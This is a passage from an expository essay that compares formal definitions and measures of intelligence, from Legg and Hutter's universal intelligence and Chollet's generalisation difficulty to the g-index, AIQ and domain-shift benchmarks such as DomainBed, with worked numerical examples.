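Legg and Hutter do this with a formula. They boiled down a collection of psychologists' definitions to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Garry Kasparov, they note, would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would be useless until people reworked it. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

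$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which is a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward that may come next. Rewards are numbers, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.
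- $E$ is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives more weight to simple environments, and each extra bit halves the weight.

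Suppose, to keep the sum short, that there are only three environments and that an agent acts by pressing one of two buttons, "up" or "down". In the steady game, up always pays. In the alternating game, which is adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's, a press pays if it differs from the one before. Both games last for 100 scored presses, and each correct press pays 0.01. The third environment is a game of chess, with the moves entered in a code of ups and downs and a reward of 1 for a win. Let the complexities be 4, 5 and 20 bits. (These are invented, and the real figure for chess would be higher.)

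| Agent | Steady (weight 1/16) | Alternating (weight 1/32) | Chess (weight about 1/1,000,000) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program that otherwise always presses down | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.047 |
| Always presses up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Learner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.089 |

The learner uses its first ten presses to find out what is rewarded, gets half of them right, and makes no mistakes after that. It scores highest, and the chess program scores lowest by a wide margin. Legg and Hutter likewise expect Deep Blue to score below even a very simple learner, because it can only play chess.

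But the result depends on the reference machine. On a machine with chess built in, the chess environment might take only 2 bits, and the other two environments 5 and 6. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the learner about 0.045. Changing the machine can change program lengths only by a limited number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the machines are simple, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to pick the right machine.

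Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore call $\Upsilon$ a definition rather than a test. They suggest that a practical version might run an agent in a large random sample of environments and replace $K$ with a measure that also counts running time.

Wang objects instead that the formula ignores resources. The agent with the highest possible $\Upsilon$ is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and future before each move. He points out that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility. Legg and Hutter reply that we don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it takes, since a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They would even call an impossibly large table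 of stored answers like Block's intelligent, provided that it worked in a huge range of environments. Wang thinks a fixed table could never be intelligent, because it doesn't adapt. The two definitions rank many ordinary systems similarly, but Legg and Hutter's is based on what a system achieves, while Wang's is based on how it gets there.

### No system adapts to every world

The no free lunch theorems limit what any definition of this kind can require. Roughly, if all possible problems count equally, every algorithm does equally well on average on cases it hasn't seen. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version, on search, in 1997, and Wolpert had already proved a counterpart for learning.

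The two buttons show why. Let a world be a list of which button gives a reward at each of 100 presses, so there are $2^{100}$ worlds. Whatever an agent has seen so far, up gives the next reward in exactly half of the worlds that match those observations, and down does in the other half. Every strategy therefore averages 50 correct presses over all the worlds, whether it learns, guesses or always presses up. A learner gains in worlds where a pattern continues, but it loses just as much in worlds where the pattern reverses as soon as the learner has noticed it.

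Some critics have concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their formula, because they don't weight all environments equally. They are right, but an agent can score well on $\Upsilon$ only because the formula gives simple worlds more weight. Wang makes a similar assumption when he requires the world to be fairly stable. If no system can adapt well to every possible world, as Armstrong accepted, then anyone who calls a system adaptive has to say which worlds count and how much.

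### Rules that agree on the past

Even with only one world to deal with, past data don't settle what the right response is. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everybody answers 10, because the $k$-th number seems to be $2k$. But the following rule fits just as well:

$$2k + c\,(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$$

The added product is zero for the first four numbers, so the rule matches them whatever $c$ is. For the fifth number the product is 24, and the rule gives $10 + 24c$. With $c = 2$ this is 58, the alternative that Legg and Hutter mention, and other values of $c$ can give any other number. The first four numbers therefore do not determine the fifth, which philosophers call underdetermination.

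People prefer 10 because they prefer the simplest rule that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor, and intelligence tests mark that preference as correct. But the simplest rule can be the wrong one. Suppose that every cat in the engineer's folder sat on a sofa and every dog stood on grass. Sorting by animal and sorting by background would give the same labels for all her photographs, and the background may well be simpler to detect. The two rules would give different labels for a new picture of a dog on a sofa. The engineer's goal makes "dog" the right answer, but the photographs don't show what her goal is. Feedback on the new picture would rule out the background rule, but only after the classifier had answered. Whether a system has responded well to a new situation therefore depends on a goal or an assumption that somebody has to supply.

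### Grading the definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar dispute over the word "probability". He argued that such a definition should be judged by how well it serves science, because it makes little sense to ask whether it is true. The definition should be close to how people already use the word, exact, fruitful (leading to laws, predictions and measurements) and, less importantly, simple. Wang applied these four requirements to intelligence, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses them to grade six definitions that might cover both people and AI.

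| Intelligence as | Main strength, according to Chen | Main weakness, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Easy to test, and useful in research on people | A machine's score may not carry over to anything else |
| Solving complex problems | Simple and intuitive | "Complex" means different things for different solvers |
| Maximising reward | Simple | Human and machine rewards are hard to compare |
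| Adapting to environments | Simple, and popular with experts | Too broad, and nobody can test every environment |
| Learning efficiently | Turns attention from results to the learning process | Children would count as more intelligent than adults |
| Predicting | Explains a lot, and researchers can test it | Leaves the link from predictions to actions and benefits unclear |

Chen treats the definitions of Wang and of Legg and Hutter as versions of one idea. He cites a survey in which 56% of the respondents, who included researchers and AI engineers, agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the eight others. But he thinks adaptation is far too broad a definition of intelligence. Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, some viruses infect several species, and birds migrate partly by instinct, yet few people would call any of this intelligence. He also objects that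 adaptation is a response to the present environment, which leaves out planning for the future.

Neither objection seriously weakens the more careful definitions. Wang counts only changes that happen within a system's own lifetime and depend on its experience, so he excludes whatever evolution has built in. Surviving freezing makes a tardigrade robust, but it doesn't count as adaptation in Wang's sense because the tardigrade didn't learn to do it. Legg and Hutter's measure takes planning into account. In their example of a playground slide, an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a larger reward one step later for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom and scores lower.

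Chen's point about testing is harder to answer. No examiner can list every environment, so any test covers only a selection, which favours some systems over others. His own proposal, which combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it, has the same problem. The no free lunch theorems also apply to prediction, so a tester would still have to choose which futures to include.

Knowledge is another difficulty for defining intelligence as adaptation. A child may adapt faster than an adult and still make mistakes that the adult knows how to avoid. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, count both flexible reasoning and accumulated knowledge as intelligence, and see no non-arbitrary way to weigh one against the other. Tests can't completely separate the two either. The brontosaurus puzzle tests reasoning, but somebody who had never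 heard of a brontosaurus would fail it. Universal intelligence also mixes them. In the steady game, the agent that always pressed up scored 1 and the learner scored 0.95, because the learner had to find out what was built into the other agent. A measure of adaptation would have to subtract such head starts, as Chollet tries to do when he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

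People would also fail in most environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention interstellar space, the deep sea and the middle of the sky, where almost all our plans would quickly fail. They think calling a language model unintelligent because its server doesn't work in a desert without power would be as unfair as calling people unintelligent for failing in these places. These are mostly failures of bodies and power supplies, so a tester can avoid them by choosing settings where the system can operate. People have also reached the deep sea and space by building vessels to live in, which counts as adapting if, as *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021) proposes, adaptation includes changing the environment. But testers still have to choose the settings, and people tend to choose ones they are good at.

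Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and reject the single scale. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it can be far better than people at some things and worse at others, in combinations not found in humans. Changes to a picture too small for people to see can make an image classifier mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If intelligence were one quantity, that mistake would put the classifier far below any human. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. A strange failure on one task and a high IQ score are therefore both weak evidence about a system's general ability. One number works tolerably well for people because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, but this may not hold for machines. Binet wrote that even his scale for children ranked intelligences without measuring them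 as one measures a length.

This counts against reading much into a single total such as $\Upsilon$, but some rankings hold under any weights. The learner ranks above random pressing, for example, because it did better in both button games and equally badly at chess. The order of the chess program and the learner can change with the weights, because each does better than the other in at least one game. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the same relation between AI systems and people.

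## How can the difficulty of generalising be turned into a number?

Chollet measures how far a new task goes beyond a system's training by how much new program code the task requires. A program that adds up a column of figures needs only a little more code to calculate the average, but much more to translate a poem. He quantifies the amount of code using a measure of length from algorithmic information theory.

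### The shortest program

The algorithmic complexity of any piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This is the same measure as the Kolmogorov complexity that Legg and Hutter use to weight environments. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. So do the first million digits of π, which look random but follow from a short formula. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it contains no pattern that would allow a shorter program. Chollet writes $H(s)$ for the complexity of $s$.

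Relative complexity, $H(s \mid t)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ when given $t$ as input. Suppose $s$ is a novel and $t$ is the same novel without its last chapter. Then $H(s \mid t)$ is roughly the complexity of the last chapter, because the program already has the rest. $H(t \mid s)$ is tiny, because the program only has to delete the last chapter. Programs are also strings of bits, so relative complexity can also measure how much one program helps in writing another.

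### Systems that write programs

In Chollet's formalism, a task is anything that produces situations, scores responses to them and gives feedback. Chess is a task, and a position on the board is a situation. An intelligent system generates a skill program, which responds to the situations. For the engineer with the cat and dog photographs, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished classifier is the skill program.

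Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The task produces a situation.
2. The system writes a skill program without having seen that situation.
3. The skill program responds.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback.
5. The system updates itself, and so does the task.

The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the curriculum. When it ends, the system writes a final skill program, which responds to a new series of situations without the system's help. The program's skill is its average score over all such series, and the tester sets a threshold, $\theta$, above which the program counts as a solution.

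Language models don't fit this division neatly, because they still adapt to their prompts after their weights are fixed. Chollet lets a skill program have working memory and adapt within its task. But he would treat a real test, in which the whole system keeps learning, as more training with blank feedback. Someone applying his formalism to a language model has to decide which part of the model counts as the system.

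### What the training solution lacks

Suppose again that every cat in the engineer's folder sits on a sofa and every dog stands on grass, but that the test also includes dogs on sofas and cats on grass. Let $TrainSol$ be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training photographs, and $Sol$ the shortest one that reaches the threshold in the test. The generalisation difficulty is

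$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol)}{H(Sol)}$$

Chollet's text describes this as the fraction of the solution that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained.

Suppose the rule for sorting by background takes 500 bits to write and the rule for sorting by animal takes 1,000. (These lengths are invented, and real ones would be far greater.) The background rule is then $TrainSol$. Some of its code, such as the part that finds outlines, also helps to recognise animals, so someone who has it needs only 600 more bits to write the animal rule. The difficulty is 600/1,000, or 0.6. If the test photographs kept the old pattern of sofas and grass, the background rule would sort them correctly too, and the difficulty would be zero.

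Chollet measures difficulty from the simplest rule that fits past data, even though Occam's razor recommends that rule, because the shortest program for the past leaves out anything that will only be useful later. In his example, a program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule is that positive numbers are true, and it fails if −0.1 also turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the answer of the nearer one gets −0.1 right.

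This version of the measure ignores what the system's makers built into it. For developer-aware generalisation, Chollet adds the system's initial state, $IS_0$, to the free input:

$$GD_{IS} = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

### Priors, experience and the full formula

A system's priors for a task are the share of the solution that its initial state already supplies:

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

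Only relevant knowledge counts, so an encyclopaedia of birds built into the classifier would cost it almost nothing. Experience, $E$, is the relevant new information that each step of the curriculum offers, added up over all the steps and divided by $H(Sol)$. At step $t$ this is

$$H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t)$$

Here $IS_t$ is the system's state at that step, and $data_t$ is the situation, response and feedback. If the system fails to learn a piece of information, that information counts again the next time it appears.

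Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into skill at tasks that require generalisation. In the version for systems that have to reach a set threshold, the formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in scope}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}}\right]$$

- $scope$ is the set of tasks $T$ that the tester has chosen.
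- $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on solving task $T$, and $\theta_T$ is the threshold.
- $C$ runs over the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, and $p_C$ is the probability of each.

Three systems learn the engineer's task, and each ends up with the whole 1,000-bit animal rule. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that one pass through the folder is a single step, that the folder contains everything a system might lack, and that $\omega_T\theta_T = 1$.

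| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty for this system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Prepared system | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Both learners start with 100 bits of the solution, none of which are in the background rule, so 500 of the 600 bits are still missing. The quick learner takes in everything on its first pass. The slow learner takes in half of what it lacks on each pass, so the passes contain 900 bits that are new to it, then 450, then 225, and the total approaches 1,800.

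The engineer has built descriptions of ears and muzzles into the prepared system. These descriptions make up 700 bits of the solution, including 500 of the 600 bits the background rule lacks. The system's priors and experience add up to 1, as the quick learner's do, because each system ends up with the whole solution and must get all of it from those two sources. The prepared system scores lower than the quick learner because it had less left to work out.

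A system that started with the complete solution, such as Block's table of replies, would score zero, however well it performed. The score also depends on how reliably a system learns. If the quick learner reached the threshold after only half of the possible curricula, its score would drop to 0.25.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

As with universal intelligence, the obstacle is that no program can find $H$ for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity. Compression software can give an upper limit on the length of a string's shortest program, but generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two such lengths, and the ratio of two upper limits can be too high or too low.

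The lengths also depend on the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in animal detector, sorting by animal might take only 450 bits. That would also make it the shortest rule for the training photographs, and the difficulty would fall from 0.6 to zero. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) calls both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's "highly subjective" because they assess software that acts on the world only through an interpreter.

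The tester also has to choose the tasks, their values and their thresholds. Chollet openly accepts this. He thinks people can currently make meaningful assessments only within the range of tasks relevant to humans, and he rejects measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale.

Priors are harder to deal with. Chollet says that quantifying them fully is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. The tester would give both systems the same tasks, fix a level of skill that both can reach, and see which reaches it with less experience. This is sensible, but it rules out comparing a person with a model trained on much of the web, because nobody has an inventory of the knowledge in such a model. It is also unclear whether the model's training text counts as priors or as experience. The choice can change the score, because priors also reduce the difficulty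 in the numerator.

In principle, Chollet wants to subtract only knowledge about the world, since a system's ways of learning are part of the intelligence he is trying to measure. He admits that the boundary between the two is subjective. For example, the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could count as either.

Chen objects that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes unlimited resources and computing time. Chollet's formula does ignore how much computation a system uses, so one that tried billions of programs on each example could score as well as one that found the right program at once. Chollet mentions that the formula could also account for computation, time, energy and risk, but he considers information the most useful factor for research. His own ARC puzzles do not quantify generalisation difficulty.

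### The g-index

To get a number that they could calculate, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, replaced the shortest program with a program in a simple language of their own. A system receives a task in English, such as searching Google and saving the results to a file. It has to answer with a chain of ready-made blocks, each of which performs one operation. The distance between two programs depends on the largest arrangement of blocks they have in common:

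$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{n_1 n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of blocks in the two programs, and $w$ is the share of settings that agree in each matched pair of blocks. If the correct program has three blocks and the system produces the first two perfectly, the distance is $1 - 4/6$, or about 0.33. The system's performance on the task, $\theta$, is 1 minus this distance.

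The same distance takes the place of relative complexity. The researchers compare a test task's correct program with the nearest program in the training set, and call the result $\Omega$. Computing power multiplied by training time takes the place of experience, and priors become a constant, $\rho$. The g-index averages the following quantity over the test tasks:

$$\sqrt{e^{12\theta}\sum_i W_i\,\frac{e^{10\,\Omega_i}}{\rho + E_i}}$$

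The sum runs over the groups of similar tasks in the training set. $W_i$ shrinks as the number of examples in group $i$ grows, and $E_i$ is the logarithm of the computation used on that group. The researchers chose the constants 12 and 10 based on trends in their experiments.

Four language models were fine-tuned on tasks from 16 groups. GPT2-345M, the smallest, had the highest score, 7,903, after training on 2,560 examples. GPT2-1.5B performed slightly better on the tasks (0.708 against 0.697) but needed twice as many examples and scored 6,390. This is the kind of trade-off Chollet's formula requires. But the test tasks were on average only 0.09 away from the training set, so the experiment involved very little generalisation.

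The formula also makes the scores less reliable by adding up the distances from a test task to every training group, including unrelated ones. Google searches are at a distance of 0.03 from other Google searches and 0.85 from scheduling tasks, so the scheduling examples contribute about 5,000 to the exponential term, while the other Google searches contribute about 1.4. Training a model on irrelevant tasks as well can therefore raise its score. If the formula counted only the nearest group, even a perfect model would score below 100 at the distances in this experiment.

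Setting the priors to a constant removes another part of what Chollet wanted to measure. All four models had already learned from large amounts of text before the fine-tuning, and the index does not lower their scores for it. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues say it is unclear how to compare such a model fairly with one trained from scratch. They suggest testing a system with and without a given prior. They also ask whether human priors should count as infinite, which would give people a score of zero under their formula.

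### AIQ

Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, measure the tests without considering the system's history. They represent each test as a point in a space, where distance from the origin measures a test's complexity and distance between two points measures how dissimilar the tests are.

Ideally, we would measure a task's complexity by finding the shortest program that reaches each level of performance and adding up the lengths. Pereyda and Holder instead train a random collection of neural networks of different sizes and find the smallest one that reaches each of thirty levels. The results are plausible. A collection of pictures in 100 classes was more complex than one in ten classes, and balancing a pole on a cart was the simplest task. When they added copies of the same images to a collection of handwritten digits, its complexity stayed constant, as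 it should, although its entropy (a standard measure of information content) rose with every copy.

To measure dissimilarity, they mix two tests in varying proportions and train a network on each mixture. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are its scores on the separate tests and $V_{mix}(p)$ is its score on a mixture with a share $p$ of the first, the dissimilarity is

$$\int_0^1 \left|\,V_{mix}(p) - \left(p V_1 + (1-p) V_2\right)\right| dp$$

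If the tests require different things of the network, its score on a mixture of them should differ from the weighted average of its separate scores. Measured by this difference, the distance between the handwritten digits and themselves was 0.00017, which is experimental noise, while their distance from the photographs in ten classes was 0.018.

A system's AIQ is the volume of the shape that its results mark out. Suppose two unrelated tests with complexities of 2 and 3 are plotted at those distances from the origin, at right angles to each other. Together with the origin, they form a triangle with an area of 3. Half marks on both tests would move each point halfway to the origin and reduce the area to 0.75. Full marks on the first test and none on the second would give the same average mark but an area of zero. High marks on one test therefore can't make up for complete failure on another,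 which suits a measure of generality. But a system that was excellent in nine directions and useless in a tenth would also score zero.

Pereyda and Holder tried the measure on agents balancing a pole in a three-dimensional simulation with bouncing balls. They used three changes to the simulation that they had hidden from the four outside teams whose agents took part. Their own baseline agent, which could not adapt, had the lowest average score but ranked higher by AIQ. They suggest that some of the other agents may generalise less well than expected.

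Another possible explanation is that even results give a higher volume than uneven ones with the same average. Each agent's score was its own performance divided by the sum of its performance and the baseline's, so the baseline should get about 0.5 on every test. On three unrelated tests of equal complexity, scores of 0.5 give a product of 0.125, while scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give only 0.108 despite their higher average. Whatever the cause, it is awkward that a measure of adaptation favoured the only agent that couldn't adapt.

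AIQ contains no term for priors or experience, so a system that had practised every test could get full marks. AIQ is closer to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence than to Chollet's measure. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes complexity, the range of possibilities in a setting, from difficulty, the challenge that a particular novelty poses within it. A busy city street is more complex than a straight country road, but it isn't new to someone who drives there every day.

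Dissimilarity comes closer to generalisation difficulty, but it is the same in both directions, whereas generalising is often harder in one direction than the other. Pereyda and Holder note that an agent trained to balance the pole under strong gravity can cope with weak gravity, but not the reverse. The g-index has the same problem. The distance between "search" and "search and save" is 0.297 in either direction, although only going from the first to the second requires an additional skill. Chollet's measure can differ by direction because removing something from a program takes less code than adding something new.

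The AIQ measurements also depend on which networks the tester trains, and they require a lot of computing time. The work had an allocation of about 950,000 hours, although most of its tasks are trivial for modern systems. Pereyda and Holder have not yet applied AIQ to large language models.

### Counting human decisions

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, counts how much people have to decide on a system's behalf. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before a system starts work, such as how strongly a network changes its weights after each mistake. The adaptivity index is

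$$\alpha = \left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{max}}\right)\rho$$

Here $h$ is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task, $h_{max}$ is the number for a system tuned by hand for that task, and $\rho$ is the system's performance relative to the hand-tuned system's. A system that needs 5 settings instead of 50 and performs 95% as well scores $0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 0.86.

Unlike the other measures, this one accounts for who does the adjusting. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's experiment would count against GPT-4.5, since Kriuk treats the choice of a prompt as a hyperparameter. But the index doesn't measure whether the tasks are new. A pocket calculator needs no settings and does arithmetic as well as any hand-tuned program, so it would score 1. Kriuk's definition of adaptive intelligence excludes the calculator by requiring a system to reconfigure itself for each task,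 but the formula omits that requirement.

A second version of the index in the same book averages how far the system sets each hyperparameter for itself, giving more weight to the important ones. This would solve the problem with the calculator if the count included its fixed design, but it leaves out performance, so a system that chose all its own settings badly would get the maximum score. Both versions need a complete list of settings, which Kriuk says must include defaults that somebody chose years ago and the settings of whatever mechanism does the adapting. Otherwise, a developer could improve the score by moving decisions to places that aren't counted. He reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether two people counting the same system would arrive at similar scores.

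An experimenter can also build the difficulty into the test instead of measuring it afterwards. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses a family of small artificial worlds governed by combinations of rules, and sets the difficulty by how many rules, and which ones, it holds back from training. The experimenter then knows exactly what is new to the system, provided that it learned only from those worlds. The paper places its three easier levels within Chollet's local generalisation and describes the hardest as a small step towards broad generalisation. The scale applies only within that family of worlds, so it cannot be used to compare a missing rule with, say, a change from photographs to drawings.

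## What do benchmarks built on a known change of data show?

One of the simplest ways to measure performance beyond training is to train a classifier on photographs and test it on drawings. The researcher knows the training data and changes one thing about the test data, such as the hospital, the camera, the country or the kind of material. Researchers call each source of data a domain. The task stays the same, so every test item has a correct answer, and the score is usually the share of items the system gets right.

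### A bound on the error after a shift

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. Suppose that training picks a classifier $h$ from a set $H$, such as all possible settings of one neural network. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of mistakes that $h$ makes on the new distribution, $T$.
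- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of mistakes it makes on the training distribution, $S$.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)$ measures how different the inputs are. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree on some share of the inputs from $S$ and some share of those from $T$, and this term is the largest gap between the two shares for any pair.
- $\lambda$ is the joint error. For each classifier in $H$, add its error on $S$ to its error on $T$. The smallest such sum is $\lambda$.

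To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest joint error. Whenever $h$ is wrong about a new item, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. They disagree on new items at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}$ more often than on training items, and on training items they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

If the engineer's classifier mislabels 5% of phone photographs, disagreement rates between classifiers change by at most 10 percentage points from the old distribution to the new one, and the best single classifier for both has a 1% error rate on each, then the engineer's classifier has an error rate of at most 5 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 17% on the new distribution.

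The bound is uninformative when the joint error is large. Suppose every review consists only of the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The inputs are identical, so the difference between them is zero. But a classifier that is right about the software reviews is wrong about all the mascara reviews, so the joint error $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

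The bound can also be useless when a perfect joint classifier exists. Suppose the engineer trains on pictures of cats on sofas and dogs on grass, then tests on cats on grass and dogs on sofas. Sorting by animal and sorting by background agree on every training picture and on no test picture, so the difference between the inputs is 1. The bound is then 100% for every classifier, including the one that sorts by animal, which makes no mistakes. Unlabelled pictures from the new domain are enough to estimate the difference between the inputs, but estimating $\lambda$ takes labelled ones, so an engineer who has none must assume that $\lambda$ is small.

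### A rebuilt test set

Scores can fall on a new test set even when researchers try to match the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, they went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr, took photographs uploaded in a similar period, and hired online workers to check them under the original instructions.

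Every model did worse. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The researchers put the loss at about five years of progress. They split the difference between the error on the old test, $L_S$, and on the new one, $L_{S'}$, into three parts, where $D$ and $D'$ are the populations from which the two tests came:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

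- $L_S - L_D$ is the effect of tuning models on the same test pictures for years.
- $L_D - L_{D'}$ is the effect of any difference between the populations.
- $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is luck in drawing the new sample.

Luck accounts for about one point either way with 10,000 pictures. If years of tuning were to blame, the latest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most chances to fit the old test. They lost slightly less. Across all the ImageNet models, the new score was roughly

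$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

in percentage points, so each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. That leaves the difference between the populations. Recht and colleagues found that they could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, and concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

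A model can score lower on new data simply because more of the items are hard. Suppose the engineer's classifier gets 95% of clear pictures right and 65% of blurry ones, whatever camera took them. It scores 92% on her phone test, where 10% of the pictures are blurry, and 83% on pictures from an animal shelter's camera, where 40% are blurry. A phone test with 40% blurry pictures would also have given 83%, so the extra blurry pictures account for the whole nine-point drop. To find out how much a new domain matters, she would have to compare pictures of equal difficulty.

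### Plain training against special methods

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of training methods meant to prepare a classifier for domains it hadn't seen. Most start with data from several domains and look for whatever stays constant across them. CORAL makes the average and spread of a network's internal features match between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain. Plain training instead pools the examples from all domains and minimises the average error.

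Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that inconsistent experiments accounted for some of the reported gains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of programs that runs every method under the same conditions on seven image collections. One collection has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and another has photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. DomainBed hides one domain, trains on the others, and tries 20 random combinations of settings for each method.

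The 2021 version of the study compared fourteen methods and trained 58,000 models. Average accuracy depended on which data the researchers used to choose the settings:

| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples held back from the training domains | 66.6% | 67.5% | 65.4% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.2% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.7% | 69.2% | 66.9% |

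Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method improved on plain training by a statistically significant amount. They concluded that none beat it by more than one point, though in their own figures CORAL was 1.8 points ahead when they left out each training domain in turn. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised the accuracy of plain training by 3.7 points, more than any special method did.

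The row for settings chosen on the test domain is included as a warning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that choosing settings this way is not a valid way to run a benchmark. One problem is that the best score may be partly luck. Suppose the engineer trains 20 versions of her classifier, each of which would get 83% of shelter pictures right in the long run. She tries each on 100 shelter pictures and reports the best score. Scores on 100 pictures typically vary by about four points either way, so if the versions make independent mistakes, the best one will score around 90%, but it would score around 83% on the next 100 pictures.

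Tuning on the test shift can also produce a real improvement that comes from the researcher's knowledge of the shift. In DomainBed's Colored MNIST, a digit's colour is correlated with the correct answer in some domains, and the correlation is reversed in another. IRM scored 52.0% and plain training 51.5% when settings were chosen on the training domains, compared with 67.7% and 57.8% when they were chosen on the test domain. Comparing a tuned IRM with an untuned baseline would therefore show a gain of 16 points, most of which comes from choosing settings on the test domain.

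DomainBed does not prevent every leak of information about the test domains. Its networks were pretrained on ImageNet, except those used on the digit datasets, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task does not address pretraining.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted that their collections were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect some cartoons. They suggested that data from different hospitals or cities would make better tests. In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published tests of this kind as WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets that includes tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite images, and online comments that mention different demographic groups. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026),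 large gaps remained on WILDS even for methods that did very well on artificial shifts.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line pattern in the rebuilt ImageNet test turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared models' accuracy on familiar and shifted data for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, satellite images, wildlife photographs and an artificial task of judging an object's pose. In each case they found a strong correlation across network designs, settings, amounts of training data and training times. The relation is roughly

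$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

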